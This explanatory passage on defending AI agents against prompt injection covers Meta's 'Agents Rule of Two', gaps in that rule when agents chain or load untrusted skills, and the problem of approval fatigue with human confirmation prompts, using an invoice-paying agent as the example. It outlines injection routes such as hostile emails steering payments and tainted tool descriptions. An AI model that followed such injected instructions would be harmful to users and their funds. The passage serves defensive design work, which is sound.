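Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, one of the subjects of *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), helps developers decide when an agent has too much power. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes input that an attacker could have written;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

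An agent that needs all three should have a human or some other reliable check on its actions. The firm's invoice agent needs all three, since it reads strangers' emails, can access the bank account and sends money. A version that only drafted payments for the owner to send would need only two.

The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't guarantee safety. An agent with only the first and third properties can't leak private data, but it could still post something harmful on a public website. Developers can also break the rule without noticing. If one agent sends messages to another, the two may have all three properties between them even though each has only two, as in the job applicant example. An agent that seems to read only trusted text still has the first property if it loads skills or tool descriptions from strangers.

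### Human approval

Most of these designs prompt the user when the software can't decide, so they depend on how carefully people answer. CaMeL prompts the user about calls that its policy doesn't allow automatically, the design by Nikolić and colleagues does so before free text reaches the agent, and the Rule of Two requires supervision for the most powerful agents.

Willison predicted in 2023 that users would soon click "OK" on everything, and the CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the system's limitations. Suppose an agent asks for 40 approvals on each of 250 working days, and one of those requests is hostile. A user who approves everything will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000 and so will have no reason from experience to look more closely, even though the hostile request may be the only one that mattered.

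Users also need to understand what they are being asked to approve. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that asks its user to approve one long line of commands that changes a setting and runs a set of tests. Most users would rather decide whether the agent may edit files in a certain folder, and that one decision could replace dozens of approvals.

For the invoice, a useful request would show the account number and its source next to the different number in the supplier register. A request that showed only the supplier's name and the amount would look correct, because those two details are correct.
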